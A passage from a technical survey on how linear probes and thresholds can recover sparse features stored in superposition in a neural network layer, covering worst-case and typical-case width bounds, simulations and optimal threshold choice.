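A linear rule can read feature i at every sparsity level up to s if and only if κᵢ > s. If no combination exists, κᵢ is infinite and a linear rule can read the feature at any sparsity level. Finding κᵢ is a linear programme, a minimisation with linear constraints that standard software solves exactly. Solving it once gives the answer for every sparsity level.

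In the triangle, the only way to write w₁ in terms of the other vectors is −w₂ − w₃, so κ₁ = max(0, 3) = 3. A linear rule therefore works with two active features and fails with three. If two features share a direction, each can be written as the other with coefficient 1. Then κᵢ = 1, and no linear rule can read either of them even when only one feature is active.

If no linear rule labels every input correctly, at most d + 2 of those inputs are enough to prove it. Anyone with the dictionary can recompute their activation vectors and check the proof without trusting the solver.

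Borobia and colleagues solved the programme for every feature of random dictionaries with n = 2d. The lowest κᵢ in a dictionary was about 3.2 at width 50, 4.4 at width 100, 6.2 at width 200 and 8.9 at width 400. So the best linear rules always recover about six active features at width 200 and eight at width 400. By the criterion of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, scoring along the features' own directions guarantees recovery of only two and three at those widths. The choice of probe nearly triples the guarantee here but barely changes its growth rate, which is close to the square root of the width (the fitted exponent is 0.498).

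A bound from the same work explains why better probes cannot escape the square root. A feature with low leverage has a direction that the others can reproduce with small coefficients. The smallest possible sum of squared coefficients is hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ), where hᵢ is the leverage. Spread over n − 1 features, their sizes add up to at most √((n − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)), and therefore

κᵢ ≤ 1 + √((n − 1)hᵢ/(1 − hᵢ)) whenever hᵢ ≤ 1/2.

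The leverages average d/n, so at least one feature has a leverage of at most d/n. If n is at least 2d, substituting this value into the formula gives the whole dictionary a limit of 1 + √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)), where the square root is the reciprocal of the Welch bound. The guarantee for an equiangular tight frame with ordinary scores is about half this limit, so optimising both the dictionary and the probes can at most roughly double the guarantee.

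Another ceiling applies even when n is only slightly larger than d. Any d + 2 directions in d dimensions satisfy a linear equation whose coefficients sum to zero. Dividing by the largest coefficient gives a coincidence like those above, in which the coefficients on each side total at most d/2 + 1. Borobia and colleagues conclude that if a dictionary has more than d + 1 features, linear rules cannot recover every feature once k exceeds d/2, rounded up. At d = 1,024 this ceiling is 512, far above the 34 that the leverage bound allows with 16,384 features.

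| 16,384 features in 1,024 dimensions | Active features always recovered |
|---|---|
| Sixteen copies of one basis, any decoder | 0 |
| Random directions, guarantee from coherence | 3 |
| Random directions, exact limit for ordinary scores | 4 |
| Sixteen mutually unbiased bases, exact limit for ordinary scores | 16 |
| Any dictionary with any linear rules | at most 34 |

### How wide the layer must be

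Garg and colleagues instead fix the number of features n and the sparsity level k, and look for the smallest width at which some dictionary and some set of probes work. Their main results require each reading to be within ε of the feature's true strength, for all strengths between −1 and 1.

A width of order k² log n is enough to always recover k active features out of n. If the coherence is below ε/k, the interference from k features is below ε. Random directions have a coherence of about 2√(ln n / d), so a width d of about 4k² ln n/ε² makes the coherence low enough. With ε = 1/2, a threshold of 1/2 then correctly separates active features from inactive ones. So at a fixed k, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width. However, the formula can give a much larger width than necessary. For 16 active features out of 16,384, it gives about 40,000 dimensions, whereas the mutually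 unbiased bases need 1,024.

Garg and colleagues also prove that the width must be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k), whatever the dictionary and the probes. They have a version for on/off features that a decoder classifies with thresholds, and its proof goes as follows.

If every probe is scaled to unit gain, the matrix M of the probes' responses to the features has ones on its diagonal. As before, its rank is at most d. Noga Alon proved that if an r × r matrix has ones on its diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than ε in size, where ε is between 1/√r and 1/2, then its rank is at least a constant times log r/(ε² log(1/ε)). We can apply this with ε = 1/k to the part of M that belongs to any group of r features. If d is smaller than the resulting bound, a constant times k² log r/log k, every such group contains two features of which one disturbs the other's probe by at least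 1/k.

One such pair doesn't make the decoder fail, since failure requires many features to disturb the same probe. To show that this happens, we can draw a graph with a point for each feature and a line between any two that interfere by at least 1/k. Every group of r points contains at least one line. By Turán's theorem, a graph with this property has at least n²/(2r) − n/2 lines. With r = n/(4k + 1), this bound equals 2kn, an average of 2k lines per feature. Each line stands for at least one large entry of M, so some probe responds strongly to at least 2k features other than its own.

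At least k of these responses have the same sign. If they are positive, activating those k features without the probe's own feature gives a score of at least 1. But the probe's own feature scores exactly 1 when it is active alone, so no threshold can classify both inputs correctly. Garg and colleagues write out only this case. If the responses are negative, we need a cutoff of 1/(k − 1) instead of 1/k, which affects only the constants. Activating the probe's own feature together with k − 1 of the others then gives a score of zero or below. An empty input scores zero, so the threshold fails again.

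Adding a bias and an activation function does not change the result. Suppose a decoder adds a bias to each score, applies an increasing function such as ReLU, and counts the feature as active when the output is positive. An increasing function cannot reverse the order of two scores, so if the decoder is always right, every score with the feature active exceeds every score with it absent, and a plain threshold would also work. The lower bound therefore applies to ReLU(Wᵀh + b), even when each feature has its own bias and the probes differ from the feature directions.

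The survey by Shi and colleagues gives no width bound for a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, and states that the lower bound does not apply to decoders with additional nonlinear computation. This is too broad for on/off features and a worst-case guarantee, because the proof by Garg and colleagues does cover one increasing function per feature. The survey's caution is justified for average accuracy, since ReLU helped when two features shared one dimension only because the measure of success tolerated rare failures. It is also justified for decoders that take more than one step. Sparse optimisation, for example, can succeed with a width of order k log(n/k), which grows linearly with k. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) makes the same distinction between single-step and multi-step decoding for sparse autoencoders. Their standard encoder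 takes a single step and remains subject to the linear limits, so the paper adds further steps to get past them.

Garg and colleagues state the theorem for k < √n. But Alon's theorem requires 1/k to exceed 1/√r, which means that n must be larger than k²(4k + 1). This holds only for k up to about the cube root of n/4. With 16,384 features, that limit is about 16, while √n is 128.

The leverage bound of Borobia and colleagues closes this gap by requiring a width of at least about (k − 1)²/2 for k up to about √n. It leaves out the factor log(n/k)/log k, but in the range that Alon's theorem misses, that factor is between 1 and 2.5 for 16,384 features, so omitting it weakens the bound by at most a constant factor. The quadratic requirement therefore holds over the whole range stated in the theorem. For larger k, the leverage bound requires more than n/2 dimensions, so a layer that must always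 recover more than about √n active features with thresholds can store fewer than two features per dimension.

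## How many active features can a threshold usually recover?

Very few sets of active features come close to the worst case. In the running example, no threshold can recover every set of five active features, because some features have several large overlaps of the harmful sign. But there are about 10¹⁹ sets of five, and a threshold of 1/2 fails on fewer than one in a hundred million of them. A typical-case guarantee allows such rare failures, since it requires only that decoding succeed with high probability when the active set is random.

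### The normal model of interference

When the active set is random, positive and negative overlaps largely cancel. In a random dictionary each overlap has variance 1/d, and the variances add, so the interference on an absent feature has standard deviation √(k/d). The worst-case bound is kμ. With 16 active features in the running example, the standard deviation is 0.125 and kμ is about 2.9. Doubling the number of active features doubles kμ but raises the standard deviation by only 41%.

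To get error probabilities, we also need the shape of the distribution. A sum of many small independent terms is approximately normal. Li and colleagues give an exact version for dictionaries whose entries are independent normal numbers with variance 1/d, so that every direction has length close to 1. The directions of absent features are then independent of h, so once h is fixed, their inner products with h (their scores) are independent and exactly normal, each with variance ‖h‖²/d. The squared length ‖h‖² averages k and typically varies by about 4% at d = 1,024.

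The scores of the active features are not quite independent. They add up to ⟨h, h⟩, so their average is exactly ‖h‖²/k, which is close to 1, and their spread around it is roughly √(k/d). The same law appears in Barron and Joseph's work on sparse superposition codes, where a receiver uses these scores to decode a message.

With a threshold of 1/2, a false alarm or a miss requires interference of about 1/2 in the harmful direction, which is ½√(d/k) standard deviations, so the two errors are about equally unlikely for any one feature. With 13 active features in the running example, 1/2 is 4.4 standard deviations, which a normal variable exceeds about once in 220,000 draws. Classifying every feature correctly on 90% of inputs requires an error rate of at most one in 155,000 per feature. The decoder meets this with 13 active features but not with 14, where the error rate is about one in 105,000.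 It succeeds on about 93% of inputs with 13 active features and about 86% with 14.

The general rule follows from a simple bound on the normal tail. A normal variable exceeds t standard deviations with probability below e^(−t²/2). Here t² = d/(4k), so each feature goes wrong with probability of at most about e^(−d/(8k)). The expected number of errors among n features is then at most n·e^(−d/(8k)), which is below 1 when

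d > 8k ln n.

In the running example, 8 ln n is about 78, so each active feature needs about 78 dimensions, and 1,024 dimensions are enough for 13.

The rule d = 8k ln n happens to closely match the requirement that the decoder be right on 90% of inputs. The rule sets the expected error count to 1 using the exponential bound, which overstates the tail by roughly a factor of ten. Under the normal model, the expected error count is only 0.07 to 0.10 for any n between a thousand and a million.

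*Necessary and Sufficient Conditions on Sparsity Pattern Recovery* (2008) proves a version of this rule for a decoder that keeps the k scores largest in magnitude. For random normal dictionaries, equal strengths and vanishing noise, the probability of finding the exact support tends to 1 as k grows if d exceeds 8k ln(n − k) by any fixed percentage. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal also simulated the decoder with 100 features and some noise, running 1,000 trials per setting. The width their formula predicted matched the width at which the success rate fell below about 99.5%.

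A theorem by Li and colleagues proves the converse for a fixed threshold of 1/2. It covers decisions that depend on any fixed number of features. For single features, the critical width is 8k ln(n − k). If d stays a fixed percentage below that width while k and n/k grow, the probability of classifying every feature correctly tends to 0. The constant 8 is therefore exact for this threshold, although other thresholds have smaller constants.

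If we accept rare failures, the width a plain threshold needs grows in proportion to k, whereas a worst-case guarantee requires it to grow roughly with k². Sparse optimisation achieves linear growth for every sparse input, as Shi and colleagues note.

### A proof for a fixed dictionary

A trained network has one fixed dictionary, whose directions need not be random. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove a typical-case guarantee in which only the input is random. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the others, so k = np is now the expected number of active features. For directions of length 1, the proof has three steps.

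The first is centring. In many dictionaries the overlaps of a feature do not average to zero. If 13 features are active and each overlaps with feature i by 0.05, they add 0.65 to its score, enough for a false alarm at τ = 1/2. The theorem removes the average effect by giving each feature the bias

bᵢ = −1/2 − p Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩.

The score plus the bias is then

sᵢ + bᵢ = (xᵢ − 1/2) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩(xⱼ − p).

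The first term is 1/2 for an active feature and −1/2 for an absent one. The sum has mean zero, and the decoder classifies the feature correctly whenever the sum's absolute value is less than 1/2. In a random dictionary the correction hardly matters, shifting a typical threshold by about 0.003 in the running example. In a tight frame whose directions add up to zero, the correction is the same for every feature, and the bias is −1/2 + k/n.

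The second step bounds the chance that the sum reaches 1/2. Bernstein's inequality applies to sums of independent terms with mean zero. If no term exceeds μ in size and the variances add up to V, then

P(|sum| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(t²/2) / (V + μt/3)).

Here μ is the coherence. The total variance V is at most p‖W‖², where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the dictionary can stretch a vector. For a tight frame, ‖W‖² = n/d, so V is at most k/d, the same variance as in the normal model. The term μt/3 is needed because a few large overlaps could produce more extreme sums than a normal variable would.

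The third step is a union bound, which adds up the failure probabilities of all n features. Setting t = 1/2 and requiring a total of at most δ gives the condition

p ≤ (1/‖W‖²) · (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6).

For a tight frame, this becomes k ≤ d · (1/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − μ/6). If the coherence is well below 1/ln n, the second term is negligible, and decoding works with high probability as long as k is well below d/ln n. The limit on k grows at the same rate in the normal model, and the constant 8 has the same origin.

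At realistic widths, however, the coherence term is not negligible. In the running example with δ = 0.1, the first term in the brackets is 0.0098. Random directions have a coherence of about 0.18, so μ/6 is 0.030 and the bracket is negative. The theorem then guarantees nothing, even for one active feature. With sixteen features per dimension, it gives a positive guarantee for random directions only at widths of about 20,000 or more.

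A tight frame at the Welch bound would have μ = 0.0303, and the theorem would guarantee recovery for an expected 4.9 active features. No such frame exists at this size, but the sixteen mutually unbiased bases come close, with 4.7. For these bases, the worst-case guarantee is better than the theorem's, because a threshold recovers every set of up to 16 active features. If the number of active features varies around an average of 11, it exceeds 16 on about 6% of inputs, so decoding succeeds on at least 94% of them.

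Most of the shortfall comes from the coherence term in the proof. Setting μ to zero in the formula would raise the guarantee to 10. The normal model gives 13 when exactly k features are active, and about 11 when the number varies from input to input as in the theorem, because inputs with unusually many active features cause most of the failures. Bernstein's inequality uses only the largest overlap and the total variance, so its bound must cover the case where every overlap is as large as the largest, but overlaps near 0.18 are extremely rare in a random dictionary.

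The theorem also has a version for estimating feature strengths, in which the decoder doubles the ReLU output to bring active features back to around 1. Every estimate is then within ε of the true strength with probability at least 1 − δ if ε²/(8 ln(2n/δ)) − εμ/6 replaces the bracket. An accuracy of 0.1 therefore requires at least a hundred times the width that support recovery needs.

### Guarantees that average over dictionaries

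Treating the dictionary as random removes the coherence term. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, a paper by Enrico Vompa from September 2026, does this for directions drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. Without noise, the interference on every feature stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ).

The proof shows that the overlap u between a fixed direction and a random one satisfies E[e^(λu)] ≤ e^(λ²/(2d)) for every λ. The right-hand side is the exact value for a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1/d, so the usual exponential bound on that variable's tails also applies to u. Multiplying this bound over the k active features shows that the interference on one feature reaches ε with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/(2k)). A union bound over the n features completes the proof. The proof works for any active feature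 strengths between −1 and 1 that do not depend on the dictionary.

Setting ε = 1/2 gives d ≥ 8k ln(2n/δ), which is the earlier rule with 2n/δ in place of n. In the running example with δ = 0.1, this bound guarantees recovery of 10 active features, whereas the theorem for fixed dictionaries guaranteed none.

But the probability δ has a different meaning here, because the bound fixes a set of active features and then draws the dictionary at random. It implies that a set of 10 active features decodes correctly in at least 90% of random dictionaries. A network has only one dictionary, and we would like to know how often decoding fails across inputs. Borobia and colleagues say the same of their own theorem for random dictionaries, and explain that a guarantee for one fixed dictionary needs further assumptions about its overlaps.

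If each set of active features fails in at most a fraction δ of random dictionaries, then these dictionaries fail on at most a fraction δ of sets on average. In the running example, the bound with δ = 0.001 covers 7 active features. The average failure rate is then at most 0.1%, so at most 1% of dictionaries can fail on more than 10% of sets. Almost all random dictionaries of this size therefore meet the success criterion with 7 active features.

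The true limit for a single random dictionary should be close to the normal model's 13, because random dictionaries of this size differ little from one another. A feature's mean squared overlap with the other 16,383 features typically differs from 1/d by only about 1%. Neither the bound nor the averaging argument applies to trained dictionaries, whose overlaps can be much less even.

### Simulations of random dictionaries

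The September 2026 paper also compared the normal approximation with simulated decoding. Each trial activated k randomly chosen features at strength 1 and computed all the scores without noise. A trial failed if the interference on any feature reached a tolerance ε. The simulations covered k from 2 to 24, n from 512 to 4,096, d from 64 to 512 and ε from 0.1 to 0.9, with 40,000 trials for each combination. The comparison included only combinations with at least 100 failures, so it did not cover failure rates below 0.25%.

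The simulated failure rates approached the predicted ones as failures became rarer, except at k = 2. The prediction adds up the failure probabilities of all the features, so it counts an input more than once if several features fail on it, which happens often when failures are common. At k = 2, the overlap between the two active features disturbs both scores equally, so the prediction counts one event as two failures, however rare it is. The main runs used directions built from random signs, and directions with normal or Laplace-distributed entries gave similar results.

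Borobia and colleagues ran a harder test with n = d², or up to about a million features. They drew a new random dictionary for every trial, decoded with a threshold of 1/2, and looked for the largest k at which at least 95% of trials recovered the exact support. The last column of the table gives the k at which the normal model predicts 95% success.

| Width d | Features n = d² | Trials | Largest k in the experiment | k in the normal model |
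|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 16,384 | 200 | 1 | 1.6 |
| 256 | 65,536 | 200 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 512 | 262,144 | 100 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 1,024 | 1,048,576 | 50 | 8 | 9.0 |

The experiment and the model agree as well as so few trials allow. At width 1,024, the predicted success rate for nine active features is almost exactly 95%. Three failures in 50 trials are therefore quite likely, and would lower the experimental limit to eight. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would give a lower confidence bound of only 92.9%.

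Borobia and colleagues had hoped to learn how the limit grows with width, but withdrew their interpretation. Curves proportional to d, d/ln d and d/(ln d)² all fit these four points about equally well. Their theorem for random dictionaries predicts growth of order d/ln d when n = d², but does not determine the constant. The comparison with the normal model is more informative than the curve fits because the model has no free constant.

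### What happens as the layer gets wider

The table below scales up the running example while keeping sixteen features per dimension. The third column shows the largest k for which the normal model predicts that every feature is classified correctly on at least 90% of inputs. The remaining columns show the expected number of misclassified features per input under four rules for setting k. All values assume random directions and a threshold of 1/2.

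| Width d | Features n | Largest k at 90% success | Errors, k = 13 | Errors, k = √d | Errors, k ≈ d/(8 ln n) | Errors, k ≈ d/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4,096 | 3 | 54 | 93 | 0.13 | 240 |
| 1,024 | 16,384 | 13 | 0.07 | 38 | 0.07 | 930 |
| 4,096 | 65,536 | 47 | below 10⁻¹² | 2.1 | 0.08 | 3,700 |
| 16,384 | 262,144 | 168 | practically 0 | 0.002 | 0.08 | 15,000 |

If k stays at 13 as d grows, errors vanish quickly, because the error rate per feature falls exponentially with d while the number of features grows only in proportion to d.

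If k grows like √d, decoding also becomes reliable, but only in very wide layers. The error rate per feature is about e^(−√d/8), so errors become rare only once √d/8 exceeds ln n. With sixteen features per dimension, that requires a width of about 9,000. At width 1,024, decoding a set of √d = 32 active features still produces 38 errors.

The rule k ≈ d/(8 ln n) keeps the number of errors nearly constant, so it gives the limit for recovering every feature correctly. That limit is almost proportional to the width. From a width of 1,024 onwards, each fourfold increase raises the limit about 3.6 times rather than 4, because ln n also grows.

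If k stays at a tenth of d, widening the layer does not help, because the interference has the same spread at every width and about 5.7% of absent features exceed the threshold. In the running example, 102 features are active and the threshold falsely detects about 920 others.

The number of active features a threshold usually recovers grows faster with width d than the number it always recovers, which is at most of order √d. At width 1,024, a threshold usually recovers 13 active features with random directions, but always recovers 16 with the mutually unbiased bases. The number for random directions becomes the larger one at a width of about 1,700. At 16,384 it is 168, while the best possible coherence guarantees recovery of only about 64.

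### Every feature right or most features right

The limits so far require decoding all n features correctly. This is a strict standard, and decoding gets worse gradually as the number of active features rises just above the limit. The next table shows the normal model's predictions for the running example.

| Active features k | False detections per input | Missed features per input | Share of detections that are correct | Inputs with every feature right |
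|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.07 | almost 0 | 99% | 93% |
| 16 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 97% | 60% |
| 19 | 2 | almost 0 | 91% | 14% |
| 32 | 38 | 0.06 | 46% | almost none |
| 102 | 920 | 6 | 9% | almost none |

With 19 active features, the decoder rarely recovers the exact set, but it finds nearly all of them and adds about two false ones. That could be accurate enough for a rough list of what the layer represents, but not for a later computation that fails if any feature is wrong.

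Accuracy per feature is a misleading way to measure "most features right". With 102 active features, the decoder classifies 94% of the 16,384 features correctly, but a decoder that reported every feature as absent would reach 99.4%. Because absent features vastly outnumber active ones, even a small false-alarm rate produces more false detections than true ones. This problem shows up in the share of detections that are correct.

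The choice of standard also changes how recovery grows with width. To get every feature right, the expected number of false detections must stay below a fixed value while the number of features grows, and this is where the factor ln n comes from. To keep 90% of detections correct or nearly so, it is enough that false detections stay below about a tenth of k. With sixteen features per dimension, the number of false detections per active feature is

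((n − k)/k) · P(a standard normal variable exceeds ½√(d/k)),

which depends only on the ratio k/d. The ratio can therefore stay fixed as the layer grows. For one false detection per ten active features, it is about 1.8%, which means 19 active features at width 1,024 and about 300 at width 16,384. The stricter standard allows 13 and 168. So a fixed share of d can work if a few false detections are acceptable, but with a threshold of 1/2 and this many features per dimension, the share has to be around 2% and not 10%.

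## Where should the threshold be set?

A threshold of 1/2, the midpoint between the average scores of absent and active features, makes falsely detecting a given absent feature about as likely as missing a given active one. But the running example has 16,364 absent features and only 20 active ones, so nearly all errors are false detections. A higher threshold removes most of them and adds only a few misses.

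The analysis below assumes that all active features have strength 1 and that interference follows the normal model with variance σ² = k/d. For active features, the variance is slightly smaller, (k − 1)/d. The formulas use k/d throughout, but the numerical results include this correction.

### False detections against misses

The table shows what the normal model predicts for 20 active features in the running example, where σ is about 0.14.

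| Threshold τ | False detections per input | Missed features per input | All errors per input | Inputs with every feature right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.8 | 0.002 | 2.8 | 6% |
| 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 84% |
| 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 89% |
| 0.70 | 0.004 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 75% |
| 0.80 | almost 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 23% |

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.64 cuts the expected number of errors from 2.8 to 0.12. Any threshold between 0.60 and 0.67 keeps this number below 0.2, so the exact value matters little. With 19 active features, a threshold of about 0.63 classifies every feature correctly on about 92% of inputs, which meets the 90% success criterion. With 20, even the best threshold falls just short. A better threshold therefore raises the number of recoverable features from 13 to 19, with the same dictionary and scores.

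### The threshold with the fewest errors

Before we look at a feature's score, the odds that it is active are p to 1 − p, where p = k/n. A score of s multiplies these odds by the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on 1 and the other on 0, which simplifies to e^((s − 1/2)/σ²). The decoder makes the fewest errors if it reports a feature exactly when the resulting odds are better than even. This happens when s exceeds

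τ = 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p).

With 20 active features, the odds that any given feature is active are 1 to 818 before we see its score. A score of 1/2 leaves these odds unchanged, because it is equally likely for active and absent features. A threshold of 1/2 would therefore be best only if half of all features were active. Each increase of σ² ≈ 0.0195 in the score multiplies the odds by e. The odds become even after 6.7 such increases, so the best threshold is 0.5 + 6.7 × 0.0195 ≈ 0.63.

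Butucea, Ndaoud and colleagues (2015), in *Variable selection with Hamming loss*, proved that this rule is optimal for the general statistical problem of finding the few nonzero averages in a long list of noisy measurements. As long as at most half of the features are active, no decoder that judges each feature by its own score alone has a smaller expected number of errors in the worst case. The result also holds when the noise is correlated across measurements, as it is here, because the same active features cause the interference on every score.

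As k grows, the best threshold rises, and it reaches 1 when d = 2k ln(n/k − 1). At that point the decoder misses half of the active features. In the running example, this happens at about 100 active features. With 102 active features, the midpoint threshold gave about 920 false detections. With the best threshold, 1.005, the decoder makes about 63 errors (12 false detections and 52 misses, each rounded). This is still poor, since reporting every feature as absent would give 102 errors.

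There is a wide range between recovering every feature and failing like this. Genovese, Jin and Wasserman (2009), in *Revisiting Marginal Regression*, argued that exact selection is rare in practice and that the number of errors is often a better measure. They divided the problem into a region where exact recovery is possible, one where a decoder can find most of the relevant variables, and one where it can do no better than report nothing. In the running example, exact recovery ends at around 20 active features and the middle region at around 100. The second boundary is gradual at this size and becomes sharp only as n/k grows without limit.

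In the middle region, using the best threshold instead of the midpoint almost doubles the number of active features the decoder can handle. If we accept errors of up to a tenth of k, the midpoint allows about 19 active features, or 1.8% of the width, while the best threshold allows 36, or 3.5%. With 36 active features, the best threshold is 0.72, and the decoder misses about two active features and adds about one false one. Both percentages stay fixed as the layer grows, provided it keeps sixteen features per dimension.

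The rule weights misses and false detections equally, but someone who monitors a network for a dangerous feature may consider a miss much worse. If a miss is c times as bad, the same argument gives τ = 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/(cp)). With 20 active features and c = 100, the threshold falls from 0.63 to 0.54. Misses become about nine times rarer, but false detections rise from one in every 20 inputs to almost one per input.

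### The threshold that gets every feature right

To classify every feature correctly, the threshold must lie above the highest absent score and below the lowest active one. The largest of N standard normal variables is about √(2 ln N). So the highest of the n − k absent scores is about σ√(2 ln(n − k)), and the lowest of the k active scores is about 1 − σ√(2 ln k). A threshold fits between them if

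σ(√(2 ln(n − k)) + √(2 ln k)) < 1.

Since σ² = k/d, this is the same as

d > 2k(√ln(n − k) + √ln k)².

When d equals the right-hand side, the two extremes meet at

τ = √ln(n − k) / (√ln(n − k) + √ln k),

which is the threshold to use. For 20 active features it is 0.64. At this critical width, the formula for the fewest errors gives exactly the same value, as Butucea and colleagues point out, so the two goals do not conflict where the choice matters most.

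The width formula slightly overestimates how many active features can be decoded reliably at realistic sizes. It allows 21 active features in the running example, but with that many active, even the best threshold gets every feature right on only about 84% of inputs.

The midpoint requires d > 8k ln(n − k) because the highest absent score must stay below 1/2, whereas with the better threshold it only has to stay below τ. Interference shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, so the required width falls by a factor of (τ/0.5)², or 4τ². This factor approaches 4 as τ approaches 1, which happens when ln k is much smaller than ln n. Misses are then so much rarer than false detections that the threshold can be set just below the active scores.

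In practice, the factor stays well below 4 because logarithms grow slowly. For 16,384 features, it is 2.5 with two active features, 1.65 with 20 and 1.37 with 128. Reaching a factor of 3 with 20 active features would require about 10⁵⁴ features in total. The saving disappears when k is a fixed share of n, since ln k and ln(n − k) are then almost equal for large n. It also shrinks as a layer with sixteen features per dimension gets wider. The better threshold raises the limit on active features by almost a half at width 1,024, but by only about a third at width 16,384, from 168 to about 220.

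Engineers derived this formula well before researchers applied it to neural networks. Fletcher, Rangan and Goyal (2009), in *On-Off Random Access Channels*, considered a wireless receiver that must detect which of n users are transmitting. Each user has a random codeword, and the receiver compares the summed signal with every codeword separately. Fletcher and colleagues used complex codewords, so their formula has k where the one for real vectors has 2k. They called the interference between users "self-noise" and noted that raising the transmission power cannot remove it, because the other users' signals get stronger too. Similarly, scaling up every feature in a layer by the same factor does not make the features easier to tell apart.

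In their 2008 proof of the earlier condition d > 8k ln(n − k), Fletcher and colleagues already placed the cut-off just above the highest absent score. But they allowed the k active scores to deviate as much as the most extreme of n − k scores would. Replacing ln(n − k) with ln k in that step gives the sharper formula.

### Setting a threshold when k varies

Both formulas depend on k, the number of active features, which usually varies from input to input. One solution is to set the threshold for the inputs where k is largest. In the running example, a threshold of 0.64 suits 20 active features and gives only about 0.006 errors per input when 13 are active.

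Another way to set the threshold is to choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and calculate the threshold from it. In the simulations for their 2009 paper, Fletcher and colleagues set the rate to 1 in 1,000 and measured the misses. With their 100 users, this meant at most one false alarm in ten trials on average. With 16,384 features, the same rate would give about 16 false detections per input, so the acceptable rate has to fall as the dictionary grows.

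The universal threshold, σ√(2 ln n), adjusts the rate automatically. *Why Gabor Frames?* (Bajwa, Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2010) credits it to Donoho and Johnstone, who proposed it for perpendicular directions. Butucea and colleagues proved that, as n and k grow, it achieves exact recovery whenever any threshold can. Setting it requires knowing σ but not p. With 20 active features in the running example, it is about 0.62 and gives 0.13 errors per input, almost as few as the best threshold. For sparser inputs it is lower than necessary, because it allows about 0.09 false detections per input whatever k is.

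The decoder can estimate σ from the activation vector. For random directions, ‖h‖² averages k, so σ is about ‖h‖/√d. The wireless receiver of Fletcher and colleagues used this idea, dividing each score by the length of the received signal before applying the threshold. Many language models rescale activation vectors to a standard length between layers. If that length is √d, the scores of absent features have a standard deviation of about 1 however many features are active. The universal threshold is then a constant, √(2 ln n), which is 4.4 in the running example.

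### Keeping the k highest scores

If the decoder knows k, it can skip the fixed threshold and report the k features with the highest scores, which amounts to choosing a new threshold for each input. With 20 active features in the running example, the highest score among absent features is typically about 0.55, and the lowest among active features is about 0.75. A fixed threshold of 0.64 fails if either score crosses it. Keeping the top 20 fails only if the highest absent score exceeds the lowest active one. If we treat the scores as independent, this happens on about 2% of inputs, compared with 11% for the fixed threshold. The number of recoverable features rises from 19 to about 23.

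Some simulations in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* count an input as a success if any threshold separates its active features from its absent ones. They therefore measure how well a decoder performs when given k, and overstate what one fixed threshold can achieve.

When the top-k decoder fails, it makes errors in pairs, because each absent feature it includes takes the place of an active one. Butucea and colleagues state that its expected number of errors is at most twice that of the best fixed threshold. The factor of two also holds on every individual input. Suppose the top-k decoder includes m absent features and leaves out m active ones. Those absent features all score at least as high as the omitted active ones. Ignoring ties, any threshold therefore either misses all m active features or falsely detects all m absent ones, so it makes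 at least m errors when the top-k decoder makes 2m.

The advantage depends on knowing k for each input. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability 20/16,384, so that the number of active features has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of about 4.5. A decoder that always reports 20 features then makes at least 3.6 errors per input on average, even with perfect scores, while decoding with the fixed threshold of 0.64 gives about 0.3 errors per input.

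Estimates of k from ‖h‖² are too inaccurate for top-k decoding. With 20 active features, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.86, so rounding it gives the wrong k on more than half of inputs. Each wrong k causes at least one error in the top-k decoder's output. The same mistake has little effect on a threshold decoder, since changing k from 20 to 21 moves the best threshold by less than 0.01. Bajwa and colleagues also recommend keeping the k highest scores when k is known accurately and using a threshold otherwise.

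### Thresholds calculated from the overlaps

The formulas so far assume that positive and negative overlaps cancel on average. If they do not, the threshold needs the centring correction from the typical-case theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues, which is the average interference on feature i:

mᵢ = p Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩.

The best threshold is then mᵢ + 1/2 + σ² ln((1 − p)/p). The theorem adds only the correction to the midpoint, so including the last term, which accounts for sparsity, would improve its bias.

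In the running example, the correction is only about 0.02 even for the most affected feature. It matters much more if all the directions share a common component. Suppose every pair of directions overlaps by 0.03 in addition to its random overlap. With 20 active features, absent features score about 0.6 on average, and a threshold of 0.64 would produce more than 6,000 false detections. The correction raises the threshold to about 1.2 and removes almost all of these false detections.

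Subtracting the average activation vector from h before calculating the scores has nearly the same effect, but neither method adjusts for changes in k. In this example, each additional active feature raises every other score by 0.03, so a typical variation of 4.5 features moves the scores by about 0.13, nearly as much as the random interference does.

Bajwa and colleagues avoid the correction by requiring the average interference to be small. They define the average coherence ν as the largest average overlap, in absolute value, between any one direction and all the others, so the correction is at most about kν. If ν and the ordinary coherence μ are both small enough, their fixed threshold recovers most sets of up to order 1/(μ² ln n) active features of similar strength. For dictionaries near the Welch bound, this limit is of order d/ln n. In 2010, they thereby established the typical-case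 growth rate for thresholding with a fixed dictionary. An older result by Donoho, which they cite, guaranteed recovery only up to order 1/μ.

The constants in Bajwa and colleagues' theorem are too large for the running example. The theorem requires μ ≤ 0.1/√(2 ln n), which is 0.023 for 16,384 features. No dictionary of this size qualifies, because the Welch bound keeps μ at or above 0.030. Without noise, their threshold is at least 10μ√(2k ln n). For random directions, this is more than ten times the universal threshold. They say the factor of 10 is conservative. They describe their threshold as independent of k, but computing it requires the total squared strength of the active features, which equals k for on/off features.

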